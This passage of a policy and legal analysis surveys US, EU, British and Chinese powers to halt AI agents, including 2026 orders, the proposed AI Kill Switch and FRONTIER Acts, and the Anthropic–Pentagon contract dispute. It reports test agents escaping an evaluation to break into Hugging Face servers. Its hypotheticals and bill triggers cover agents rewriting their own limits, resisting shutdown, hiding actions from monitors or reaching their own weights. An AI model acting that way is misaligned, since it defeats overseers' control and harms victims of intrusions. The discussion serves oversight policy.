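The NSA's director has a parallel power for classified and military systems. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (12 June 2026) lets the director send an emergency directive to the head of any agency that owns or operates a national security system. The directive can require the agency to take "any lawful action" over the system's operation, including when another organisation runs it for the agency. A committee of four officials, representing the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies, the White House budget office and the NSA, can issue similar directives.

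This is the closest any of the year's presidential documents comes to a power to stop an agent. The memorandum covers information security and does not mention AI agents, so the director would have to identify a substantial threat to the security of such systems. An agent that leaks classified files would be such a threat, but one that sends trucks to the wrong depot might not be.

### Warrants and injunctions

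Courts have authorised the government to stop software on private computers. In 2011 a federal court in Connecticut let the government replace the servers controlling Coreflood, a network of infected machines, and command those machines to stop running the malware. In 2021 the FBI obtained a warrant to delete hackers' hidden access tools from hundreds of privately owned Microsoft Exchange servers. Both cases involved criminals' software, so nobody was going to defend it in court.

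To get a search warrant, federal agents must show a judge probable cause that they will find evidence of a crime or property used in one. They can apply by telephone and get an answer within hours. The warrant lets them seize a server even if its owner is not a suspect, which would stop any part of the AI agent running on it. The owner usually contests the warrant afterwards, by asking the court to return the property.

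When an AI agent breaks into a computer, it may be unclear whether anyone committed a crime. The main computer-crime statute applies to people who knowingly or intentionally access computers without permission, and prosecutors may struggle to prove that intent if no person told the agent to break in. This matters less early in an investigation. When Hugging Face reported an unknown intruder in July 2026, the intrusion looked like an ordinary crime and might well have supported a warrant. The case for a warrant would have been weaker once OpenAI had identified the intruder as its own test agents, although by then the company was cooperating.

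An injunction is a court order that requires someone to do something or to stop doing something. The federal government, a state or a victim can seek one if a law gives them a claim. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, can seek one against an unfair or deceptive business practice. In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, on evidence of immediate and irreparable harm. The order lasts up to 14 days unless the judge extends it. Unlike a warrant, it can require the firm's own engineers to close accounts and revoke credentials, and refusal is contempt of court.

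Injunctions can also keep an agent running. A firm or its customer can ask a court to suspend a government order, as Legion LegalTech did. A customer can ask a court to make a developer honour a contract to provide a model, but courts usually prefer to award damages for broken service contracts.

| Power | Who may use it | Finding needed | Speed | Can it compel a stop? | Can it compel continued operation? | How a firm can contest it |
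| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Production Act | President, through departments | Necessary or appropriate for national defense | Days to weeks | Only indirectly | Probably, for a service the firm already sells | Reject the order on permitted grounds; sue |
| Emergency economic powers | President | Emergency with a substantial foreign source | Immediate once declared | Yes, where there is a foreign interest | Doubtful | Sue, for example over informational materials |
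| Section 706 | President | War or threat of war, for wire facilities | Immediate once proclaimed | Yes, if the servers qualify | Yes, through federal control | Dispute the coverage or the compensation |
| CISA emergency directive | CISA | Substantial threat to agency information security | Hours | Yes, on civilian federal systems | Not a private firm's service | Through the agency or its contract |
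| NSA emergency directive | NSA director | Substantial threat to national security systems | Hours | Yes, on those systems | Not a private firm's service | Through the agency or its contract |
| Export controls | Commerce Department | Risk of diversion, or an emerging technology | About 90 minutes in June 2026 | Foreign access only, and the law is disputed | No | Sue on narrow grounds; negotiate |
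| Search warrant | Federal agents, with a judge's approval | Probable cause | Hours | Yes, by seizing equipment | No | Ask for the property back |
| Injunction | Court, at a party's request | Legal claim and irreparable harm | Hours to weeks | Yes | Sometimes | Oppose it, then appeal |

### Who leads in a major cyber incident

Presidential Policy Directive 41, which President Obama issued in July 2016, sets out which agency leads each part of the response to a significant cyber incident, meaning one likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, the economy, or public health and safety, among other interests. The Justice Department, acting through the FBI and a joint task force, leads the effort to find and pursue those responsible. The Department of Homeland Security, in practice CISA, leads assistance to victims. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence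 support. The agencies can also form a coordination group, as they did after the SolarWinds intrusion.

Directive 41 appears to be still in force. CISA based its December 2024 draft update of the national cyber incident plan on it. The memorandum of 12 June 2026 rescinds two older directives on the security of government systems, but not Directive 41. This evidence is not conclusive, because a president can replace such a directive without publishing the new one.

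Under this division, the FBI would have led the investigation of an attack like the one on Hugging Face, and CISA would have offered help to the company. Neither would have gained new power over OpenAI, because the directive does not change any agency's legal authority. The division also fits badly when the attacker is a cooperative American firm that has lost control of its agent, because the FBI is pursuing a company that may need CISA's help. A control incident that threatens no computer or network, such as an unauthorised payment, may fall outside the directive.

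### What the military may do at home

Suppose a sergeant at the army depot revokes the freight agent's login, but the agent keeps sending harmful instructions to carriers and the developer refuses to close the account. The colonel now wants her unit to take over the developer's servers.

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly authorises it. Department of Defense rules also bar service members from taking a direct part in searches, seizures and arrests, so the colonel cannot send soldiers to a data centre to carry out the FBI's warrant. She can defend the depot's own network, because that has a military purpose, and she can share information with the FBI. The main exception, the Insurrection Act, lets the president, but not the colonel, use troops when ordinary law enforcement has broken down.

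The colonel has some freedom to help civilians in an emergency. The department's directive on defense support of civil authorities normally requires senior officials to approve such help. But if a civil authority asks for help, conditions are imminently serious and there is no time to get approval, a local commander may act immediately to save lives, prevent suffering or limit great property damage. This immediate response authority excludes any use of military power over civilians that is "regulatory, prescriptive, proscriptive, or compulsory". If the agent were disabling a city's hospital, the colonel could lend technicians at the city's request. They could work on the hospital's systems with its consent, but they could not force their way into the developer's systems.

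Cyber Command has the skills to enter the firm's servers but lacks the authority. Federal law lets the secretary of defense conduct cyber operations, when properly authorised, to defend the country, including against attacks by foreign powers. A 2018 statute allows action against sustained campaigns by Russia, China, North Korea and Iran, but only in foreign cyberspace. A Californian company with a faulty agent is not a foreign power, and its servers are in the United States. The command can defend the Defense Department's networks and help a civilian agency that asks. To operate inside the firm's systems, it would normally need the firm's consent or a court order that a civilian agency had obtained.

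The remaining possibility is an order from the president. *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) is the leading case on whether he can take over private industry without a statute. During the Korean War, President Truman expected a strike to halt steel production, so he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills to keep them running. The Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3. Justice Black wrote for the Court that the order needed a basis in the Constitution or an act of Congress, and that the president's command of the armed forces did not supply one.

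The usual test now comes from Justice Jackson's separate opinion. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents a seizure power in labour disputes. Jackson added that the Constitution did not make the president "Commander in Chief of the country, its industries and its inhabitants".

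A colonel who took the developer's servers on her own authority would therefore have a much weaker legal case than Truman had. A president would have a stronger case under a statute that allows seizure. Section 706 does so during a war or threat of war. A Cold War provision of the selective service law also lets the president take possession of a plant if its owner refuses an order for articles or materials that Congress has authorised for the armed forces, though it is unsettled whether access to a model counts as an article or material. The Youngstown rule applies whether a president wants a firm's model switched off or kept on, but it does not stop the military from switching off its own equipment.

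### The orders and agreements of 2026

President Trump issued several documents in 2026 that could have assigned a power to stop AI systems. The first was Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, published in full in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the NSA's director uses a classified test of models' cyber abilities to decide which are "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. CISA must also issue directives for civilian federal systems, and the attorney general must prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

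The order has no provision for stopping a model, and its third section says explicitly that it does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing one. Ten days later the Commerce Department required a licence for Fable 5. The requirement does not directly conflict with the order in law, because the order leaves each department's existing powers intact and Lutnick invoked export law. But the voluntary scheme did not protect developers from being required to get a licence.

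The administration discussed the details of the voluntary scheme with companies in August but did not publish them. Fortune (2026) quoted Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who called that decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules". Requests can work without formal power behind them. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. OpenAI had good reason to agree, because it had just seen Anthropic lose two products in one evening.

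In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* of 5 June 2026, Trump directed the armed forces and intelligence agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system on which their personnel depend. The phrase "without Federal Government knowledge and approval" follows the last item. If it applies to the whole list, a developer may keep an off switch that it uses only with permission, but if it applies only to modifications, the developer may not keep one at all.

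The memorandum binds agencies, so it affects firms mainly through contracts. As far as the law permits, agencies must terminate contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. Crowell & Moring (2026) expects the policy to become contract requirements. If the army depot depends on the freight agent for its missions, the developer's ability to close the depot's account is the kind of control the policy is meant to remove.

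The memorandum also requires "controllability", defined as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. That could include a shutdown, but the memorandum does not assign that decision to any official. Its definition of AI incident response covers malfunctions, attacks, degraded performance and lost data. It does not clearly cover an agent that works perfectly but does something nobody asked for. A classified annex was due by early September, so the public text may not be the whole policy.

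On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceX and Nvidia, and the president of OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each firm is to monitor its models in training and use, have an internal team check its controls, bring in outside auditors, and have an independent committee of its board review the reports. The accord specifies no penalties, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI*. An auditor who finds a dangerous agent can report it, but the firm decides what to do. Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the vice president praised working with AI companies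 instead of regulating them.

An executive order issued the same day replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the executive branch's language, but it did not change the statutes that all these powers depend on.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* names its four leaders: Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Department of Defense's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff. Trump said their task is to coordinate the government's work on AI and its dealings with companies, consumers and other groups. Neither the Hindustan Times article nor Crowell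 & Moring's summary of 26 October mentions a charter giving the Force legal powers, or any publication other than a planned report on AI's risks and opportunities. The planned report is due after 120 days, around 1 February 2027 if the count began with the announcement.

None of these orders and agreements lets an official stop a private firm's agent, and the Force's membership does not add that power. Ferguson's commission can ask a court for an injunction, but it could do that before the Force existed. The four leaders do not include the commerce secretary, whose letter took Fable 5 offline, or the director of CISA.

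## Proposed laws that would let the government order a shutdown

Existing law does not give the government the power to stop a private firm's agent, but several proposals from 2026 would create it. The most detailed is the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced on 23 July. The bill would let the secretary of homeland security, acting through CISA, order a large AI company to slow, suspend or shut down its system.

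### Which systems and incidents the bill covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at American cloud prices. It applies to a company that operates such a system (or a product containing one), offers it to others through a hosted service or programming interface, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Firms that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. CISA would have to update these definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

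Read literally, the revenue test leaves out the newest models, whose behaviour people know least about. A model released in June earned nothing the year before, so the act's duties would not apply to its developer for that model until at least January. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 would both have been exempt in July 2026. However, a court might treat a firm's successive models as one technology, and CISA could close the gap by rule.

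The secretary could issue an order after any of four kinds of incident, provided it happened outside "red-teaming or other structured testing":

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
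- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Unintended conduct meets the bill's threshold only if it kills ten people or costs $100 million, but a loss-of-control scenario requires no minimum harm. The bill's examples of such a scenario include a system that changes its own safety restrictions without permission or gains access to its own weights. NIST, the NSA and CISA limited their October definition of a control incident to "significant" actions, but the bill has no such limit. The bill also covers hijacked agents, which their definition excludes, because an agent that follows an attacker's hidden instructions is pursuing a goal its operator did not intend. CISA would therefore not have to establish the cause before acting.

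### How an order would work

Suppose the freight company has limited its agent to ten cancellations an hour. At noon on a Monday, the agent rewrites the limit and starts cancelling everything. This looks like a loss-of-control scenario, because the agent has changed an operational rule without authorisation. The developer is large enough for the act to apply, so it would have 15 days to report the incident. The freight company calls CISA the same afternoon, without waiting for the developer's report.

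The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement. The secretary would also have to determine that an incident has occurred, so a well-founded fear that one is about to happen would not be enough.

The order must be proportionate to the incident. It may require the developer to stop the model from answering requests, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, or shut the system down. When CISA writes its rules, it must consider requiring firms to be able to take milder steps, such as slowing the model, reducing its computing power, disabling one capability, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. It must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. In the freight case, suspending one account would probably be proportionate.

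The developer's engineers would carry out the order. Anadolu Agency, the Turkish state news service, notes that the department would get no direct access to the company's servers. The developer would have to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry (the automatic records of what the system did), notify affected customers where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or other forensic work, and the secretary would report to Congress.

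The developer would have two days after the order to ask the secretary to reconsider. The request would not suspend the order. The secretary would have five days to answer, and a failure to answer would count as a refusal. The developer could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no expiration date for orders and does not explain what a developer must show before restarting the system.

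Even a prompt order would not cover every part of the freight agent. The act would not apply to the freight company, because the company does not offer the system to anyone else. The secretary therefore could not order the company to revoke the agent's login to the booking system. If the harness can switch to another firm's model, CISA would need to find that firm and start again.

### What it means for the Department of Defense

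The bill gives the Department of Defense no role. The secretary of homeland security would not have to consult the secretary of defense. CISA would have to consider disruption to critical infrastructure, but that requirement does not mention military operations.

The bill also does not exempt systems that the military uses. If the army depot reaches a model on the developer's own servers, a full shutdown would cut off the depot along with every other customer. But a military unit that runs a copy on its own network is not a covered company, because it does not sell the model. A contractor running the copy could be covered, but only if it met the revenue test.

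The bill is unclear about whether a developer must be able to stop copies of its model that it does not operate. It requires a firm to be able to shut down "a covered technology of such covered entity", which could mean only the systems the firm operates or every copy of its model. The broader reading would conflict with the June memorandum, which tells defense agencies to prevent companies from disabling AI systems that the agencies' personnel depend on. A statute would override the memorandum, but CISA could avoid the conflict by adopting the narrower reading in its rules.

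### Whether it would have applied to Hugging Face

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as an answer to both the Hugging Face attack and the dispute over Anthropic's models, although the bill fits neither case well.

The bill might not cover the attack on Hugging Face, because it excludes structured testing and OpenAI's agents attacked during a cyber evaluation. Arguably it could still apply, since it defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could reply that the evaluation was still under way. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill also covers only systems offered to third parties. That would exclude the unreleased research model, and GPT-5.6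 Sol would have been covered only if it had passed the revenue test in its first year.

The draft's timing may explain the poor fit. The copy on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack and eight days before OpenAI admitted to it. The sponsors introduced the bill on 23 July. If the bill excluded only incidents that stay inside the test environment, it would cover future escapes without making firms report every test in which an agent misbehaves as planned.

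The reporting deadline would have come too late in any case. If the reporting period had started on 27 June, when OpenAI's staff found the agents' message board, the report would have been due on 12 July, in the middle of the break-in.

The June dispute over Anthropic's models was about deliberate misuse, and nobody reported that Fable 5 had pursued a goal of its own or caused deaths or large losses. Lieu argues that the June export order shows why the government needs a proper procedure, since "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure". That is a good argument for a law, but the Commerce Department would probably still have needed export law to act against Fable 5.

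### What defiance would cost

A firm could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day for breaking the act's ordinary rules and up to $20 million a day for defying a stop order. The larger penalty would burden a small firm far more than a large one.

| Annual revenue | Revenue per day | $20 million as a share of a day's revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $500 million (the smallest covered firm) | $1.4 million | 1,460% |
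| $7.3 billion | $20 million | 100% |
| $50 billion (a large developer, for illustration) | $137 million | 15% |

The large developer in this example would lose more by switching off its main product than by paying the maximum penalty, so the fine alone might not persuade it to obey. Its loss would be less than the revenue it gave up, because a model that isn't running costs less to operate. The secretary could impose the fine only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The bill also lets the secretary refer a violation to the attorney general, who can sue. A firm that ignored the resulting court order would be in contempt, which is probably a more serious threat than the fine.

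### The FRONTIER Act and California's plan

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would give the commerce secretary a similar power. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote it mainly to require safety plans, incident reports and independent checks. *The Frontier Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning.

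According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act section by section* (2026), the secretary could restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding in writing that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could also issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The time limits and penalties below come from a summary by PolicyRisk, a service that tracks legislation.

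| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who gives the order | Secretary of homeland security | Secretary of commerce |
| Trigger | An incident that has already occurred | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| A developer's internal tests | Excluded | Within reach of an order |
| Duration | No limit stated | About 45 days if provisional; up to 90 days if final, renewable |
| Maximum penalty for defiance | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day; up to 10 years in prison if wilful |

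The FRONTIER Act covers Setting A, where a developer tests its own agents, and it allows the government to act before harm occurs. Individuals could also face prison, which they can't treat as a business expense. The Act's weakness is its high threshold. The Hugging Face attack was a serious crime against one company, but an official might have struggled to call it an imminent catastrophe.

California may act before Congress. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill with a shutdown requirement in 2024, then asked state agencies for proposals on the same subject on 18 September 2026 (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). His panel of four experts reported in November. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes a plan to let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Officials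 would use this power when a company refuses to contain its system, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Developers would have to show they can shut down their models, and would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical safety incidents.

These are recommendations, and legislators could not introduce bills based on them until 7 December. A state order that cut off a federal agency would also face a strong constitutional challenge, because states have little power to interfere with federal operations.

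### Objections to a government shutdown power

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls it "very unlikely" that officials could immediately use such a law against a cyber intrusion. He is surely right about an attack that takes minutes, because the secretary has to hear about it, consult two other officials and decide that it meets the definition. OpenAI is working towards fully automatic shutdown for severe problems, according to The Next Web (2026), and only a mechanism of that kind could keep up with a fast agent.

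But some incidents are slow. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were inside its systems over three days, after weeks of warning signs at OpenAI. A stop order would also be useful when a firm knows what its agent is doing and refuses to stop it, or when stopping it would cost the firm a lot of money. The separate duty to maintain a working shutdown mechanism does not depend on how quickly the secretary can act.

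Thierer also expects firms to do the legal minimum and stop competing on safety, while Chinese developers carry on without the same burden. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, instead predicts that firms that can stop their agents will win customers their rivals can't. Neither offers much evidence about AI companies.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, argued in a paper of 4 November that technical kill switches are redundant, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Firms that host their own models can already stop them, as Anthropic did on the evening it received the export letter. For those firms, the bill would add little technology, but it would require them to keep that ability working as systems become more complicated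 and would let an official order them to use it.

CyberScoop's opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* warns that attackers could exploit a mandatory switch. It compares the switch to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the NSA developed in 1993 with built-in government access. A year later, researchers found a flaw that let others abuse that access. The article also predicts that foreign governments will hesitate to run essential services on American AI agents that the US government can order shut down.

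The security objection is weaker for a model on its developer's servers, because the developer can always switch off its own machines and the department gets no access to them. If the bill required an off switch in copies that customers run, the developer would need a remote connection to each copy. An attacker who took over one of those connections could shut down a hospital's system or a military one. The concern about foreign customers is valid in both cases, although the events of June had already given those customers reason to worry.

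### Political misuse

Thierer calls a mandatory switch over any communications technology "extraordinarily dangerous" if someone abuses it, and also raises free-speech concerns. A 2010 proposal for emergency government control of the internet failed partly because of such fears. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the decision to a cabinet member whom the president can dismiss. That official could find that a system had concealed an "intention", which is very hard to prove or disprove, or that it had briefly pursued a goal nobody set. An administration could use either finding against a company it disliked.

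Under the bill, an order must be proportionate, Congress must receive a report, and a court can review the decision. The June export letter had fewer checks. A group of senators complained about that episode in the Office of Sen. Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), warning that even a justified intervention can do harm if its standards are opaque or improvised. The bill still sets no deadline for the report to Congress, and it exempts the company's nonpublic information from disclosure laws, so outsiders might never see the evidence. The secretary could also show favouritism by not acting, because the bill never requires an order.

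Making orders expire would help more than narrowing the list of triggers. Congress could let the secretary order a shutdown alone for a few days and require a court's approval to extend it. A company that had lost control of an agent would still have to stop it at once, and a secretary with a weak case could not keep a rival's product offline for months.

### What supporters and developers want

The sponsors cite polling by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. Their supporters include Americans for Responsible Innovation and ControlAI, which both campaign for stricter AI rules. ControlAI's Connor Leahy calls the bill a good step but wants more done about the risk of human extinction.

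The two leading developers accept some form of compulsory stopping but disagree on how it should work. OpenAI wrote to Newsom on 20 October to support requiring developers to build and use shutdown controls. *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ (2026)*, a Russian news report comparing the two firms' proposals, says that OpenAI rejects a single universal button. Depending on the incident, someone might have to halt training, isolate an agent, cut its access to tools or suspend a whole service. OpenAI wants developers, computing providers and the businesses using the model each to be responsible for what they control. In the freight example, this would put a duty on the freight company and the cloud company, which Lieu's bill does not. OpenAI's letter addressed California law, so it does not endorse his bill.

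In its letter of 15 October, Anthropic prefers to leave the decision to a court. Under its proposal, the state's attorney general could ask a judge to suspend a model's deployment, internal use or further development after an independent review confirmed a risk of catastrophic harm. CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI* reports that the company opposes a requirement to build shutdown switches for entire models and favours disabling one agent or one customer's access. The Russian account differs slightly in listing the whole model among the levels at which Anthropic's "circuit breakers" could work.

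Both firms would have to obey whatever law passes and have an interest in keeping their products online. Anthropic's approach gives more protection against a politically motivated order, but the independent review would have to be very fast to help with an agent that has already escaped human control.

### Powers in Europe, Britain and China

The European Union can already remove a model from its market. Since 2 August 2026, Article 93 of the EU AI Act has let the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider and accept binding commitments instead. A provider that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion could be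 fined up to $1.5 billion, which equals 75 days of the American bill's maximum penalty.

The power is better suited to a model that is dangerous to sell than to an agent that is misbehaving right now. It applies to the European market, so a provider could comply and still run the model in California. The act also excludes most research and testing before a model goes on the market, much as Lieu's bill excludes structured testing.

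The EU act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whoever runs them. Selling a product to an army as well as the public does not exempt it, so the Commission could still act on its civilian use. Each member state decides how to stop a system that only its armed forces use.

Britain has no equivalent law on AI, but ministers could turn to Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. It allows emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, provided the need is urgent and existing law would be too weak or too slow. These can prohibit activities, requisition property and provide for deploying the armed forces, so ministers could in principle use them to stop an agent running on British servers. The regulations lapse after 30 days, or sooner if Parliament does not approve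 them within seven days of receiving them. Ministers did not use these powers even during the Covid-19 pandemic, which suggests they would use them only in a very large AI emergency.

China relies on its general control of online services. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require providers to stop generating illegal content once they find it, and to restrict or suspend users who use the service to break the law. If a provider refuses to correct a violation, or the violation is serious, regulators can order it to suspend the service. The measures exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory's internal test would fall outside them.

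China's Cybersecurity Law goes further in an emergency, when officials can temporarily restrict network communications in a particular area with the State Council's approval. This would cut off an agent there along with everything else. The law leaves the protection of military networks to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Lieu's bill does not mention military networks.

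### The bills in December 2026

Lieu's bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. He wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, after which the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that lawmakers can't rush AI legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

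*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined AI package in December. Instead, his co-author, Trahan, began to rewrite the act. As introduced, it would have stopped states from adding their own rules on audits, risk disclosure and incident reporting. Trahan now wants to override only weaker state laws, which would leave California more room for its plan. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that she may go ahead without Obernolte. In September, a bipartisan group in the Senate discussed a power to block the release of unsafe models, but it had taken the idea no further by late October.

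The main AI dispute over the annual defense authorization act concerned chips. After a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, members of both parties sought to add export restrictions, including a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China or letting Chinese customers use them remotely. The CyberScoop article describes one of the proposed additions, the Chip Security Act, as a kill switch for chips. As introduced in 2025, that act mainly required exported chips to be able to verify their location. That requirement would not let the government order a developer to stop an agent.

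Democrats will control both houses from January, and Lieu will be the fourth-ranking Democrat in the House. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects them to press for safety rules on the most advanced models, with support from some Republicans. President Trump has called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" and could veto a bill. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each house, but Democrats will have about 60% of the House and 56 of the 100 senators.

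## Who can switch off a model that the military uses

Lieu's bill would probably not reach a copy of a model that a military unit runs on its own network. In Setting C, the rules about stopping an agent come mostly from military orders and the contract between the firm and the armed forces. The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense began over two clauses in such a contract and became one about who controls a model after delivery. In the lawsuits, both sides had to explain what Anthropic could do to its model on a classified network.

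### The two uses that Anthropic excluded

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The first agencies got it through the software firm Palantir, according to the *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In March 2025 the Department of Defense began using Claude Gov, a version for national-security work.

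Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounted the contract's history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than its commercial policy and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. After vetting the company for 18 months, the department gave it a Top Secret facility clearance while both bans were in place.

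Anthropic thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to carry out lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. So the company objected partly on principle and partly because it thought its product might malfunction.

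In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's generative AI platform. The department wanted a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" term.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth said, the department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cut it off from defense work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats implied Anthropic was both too dangerous to use and too important to lose.

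Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Both allowed a phase-out of up to six months, during which the department would keep running Claude. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in that period. The government was therefore claiming the right to expel the supplier while keeping its model running in the meantime.

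### Refusal, ban and shutoff

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. A supplier could block a military use in several ways, and participants in the dispute often conflated them.

Suppose an army depot runs a logistics agent on a classified network, using its own copy of a commercial model. An officer asks the agent to plan an ammunition delivery, and the model refuses. The refusal results from training that the developer finished months earlier, and nobody at the firm makes a decision at the time. The officer may get the plan by rewording the request. The agent also keeps running after a refusal, so refusals can't be used to stop an agent that is misbehaving.

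Even if a contract forbids a use, the model may still carry it out. The firm can complain, sue or end the contract, but only if it finds out. Lin found that Anthropic's policy for the department was purely contractual and that the company could not enforce it by technical means.

To shut a model off remotely, someone at the firm must decide to stop it and have a connection to the computers running it. Of these controls, only a remote shutoff could let the developer halt a model in the middle of an operation, and the department's case originally relied on that control.

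Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, also described a fourth kind of control. He said Anthropic's leaders stated at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its bans. An officer waiting on that call would feel that the firm had a veto, but could technically use the model without an answer. The call would affect only whether that use broke the contract.

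### What Anthropic could do on a classified network

In the 2 March memo that justified the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic could make its software stop working, or alter the model's behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". In a sworn statement on 17 March, he called it "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

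Anthropic answered with statements from its chief science officer and its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy. Michael filed another statement a week after his first, dropping the shutoff claim and discussing only the risk from new model versions. The department later told the court that real-time access was not its "true concern".

| What the developer might do | What the department argued | What the evidence showed |
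| --- | --- | --- |
| See how the model is used | The model could contain hidden backdoors | Anthropic cannot read the department's prompts. A monitor on Claude Gov scores them for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores |
| Change the model | At first, that Anthropic could alter it during an operation; later, that it could hide a change in a new version | A deployed model is static. Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the department tests and approves |
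| Make it refuse | Training could cause refusals when lives depend on the model | Training does affect refusals. The documented case involved the commercial version at a health agency |
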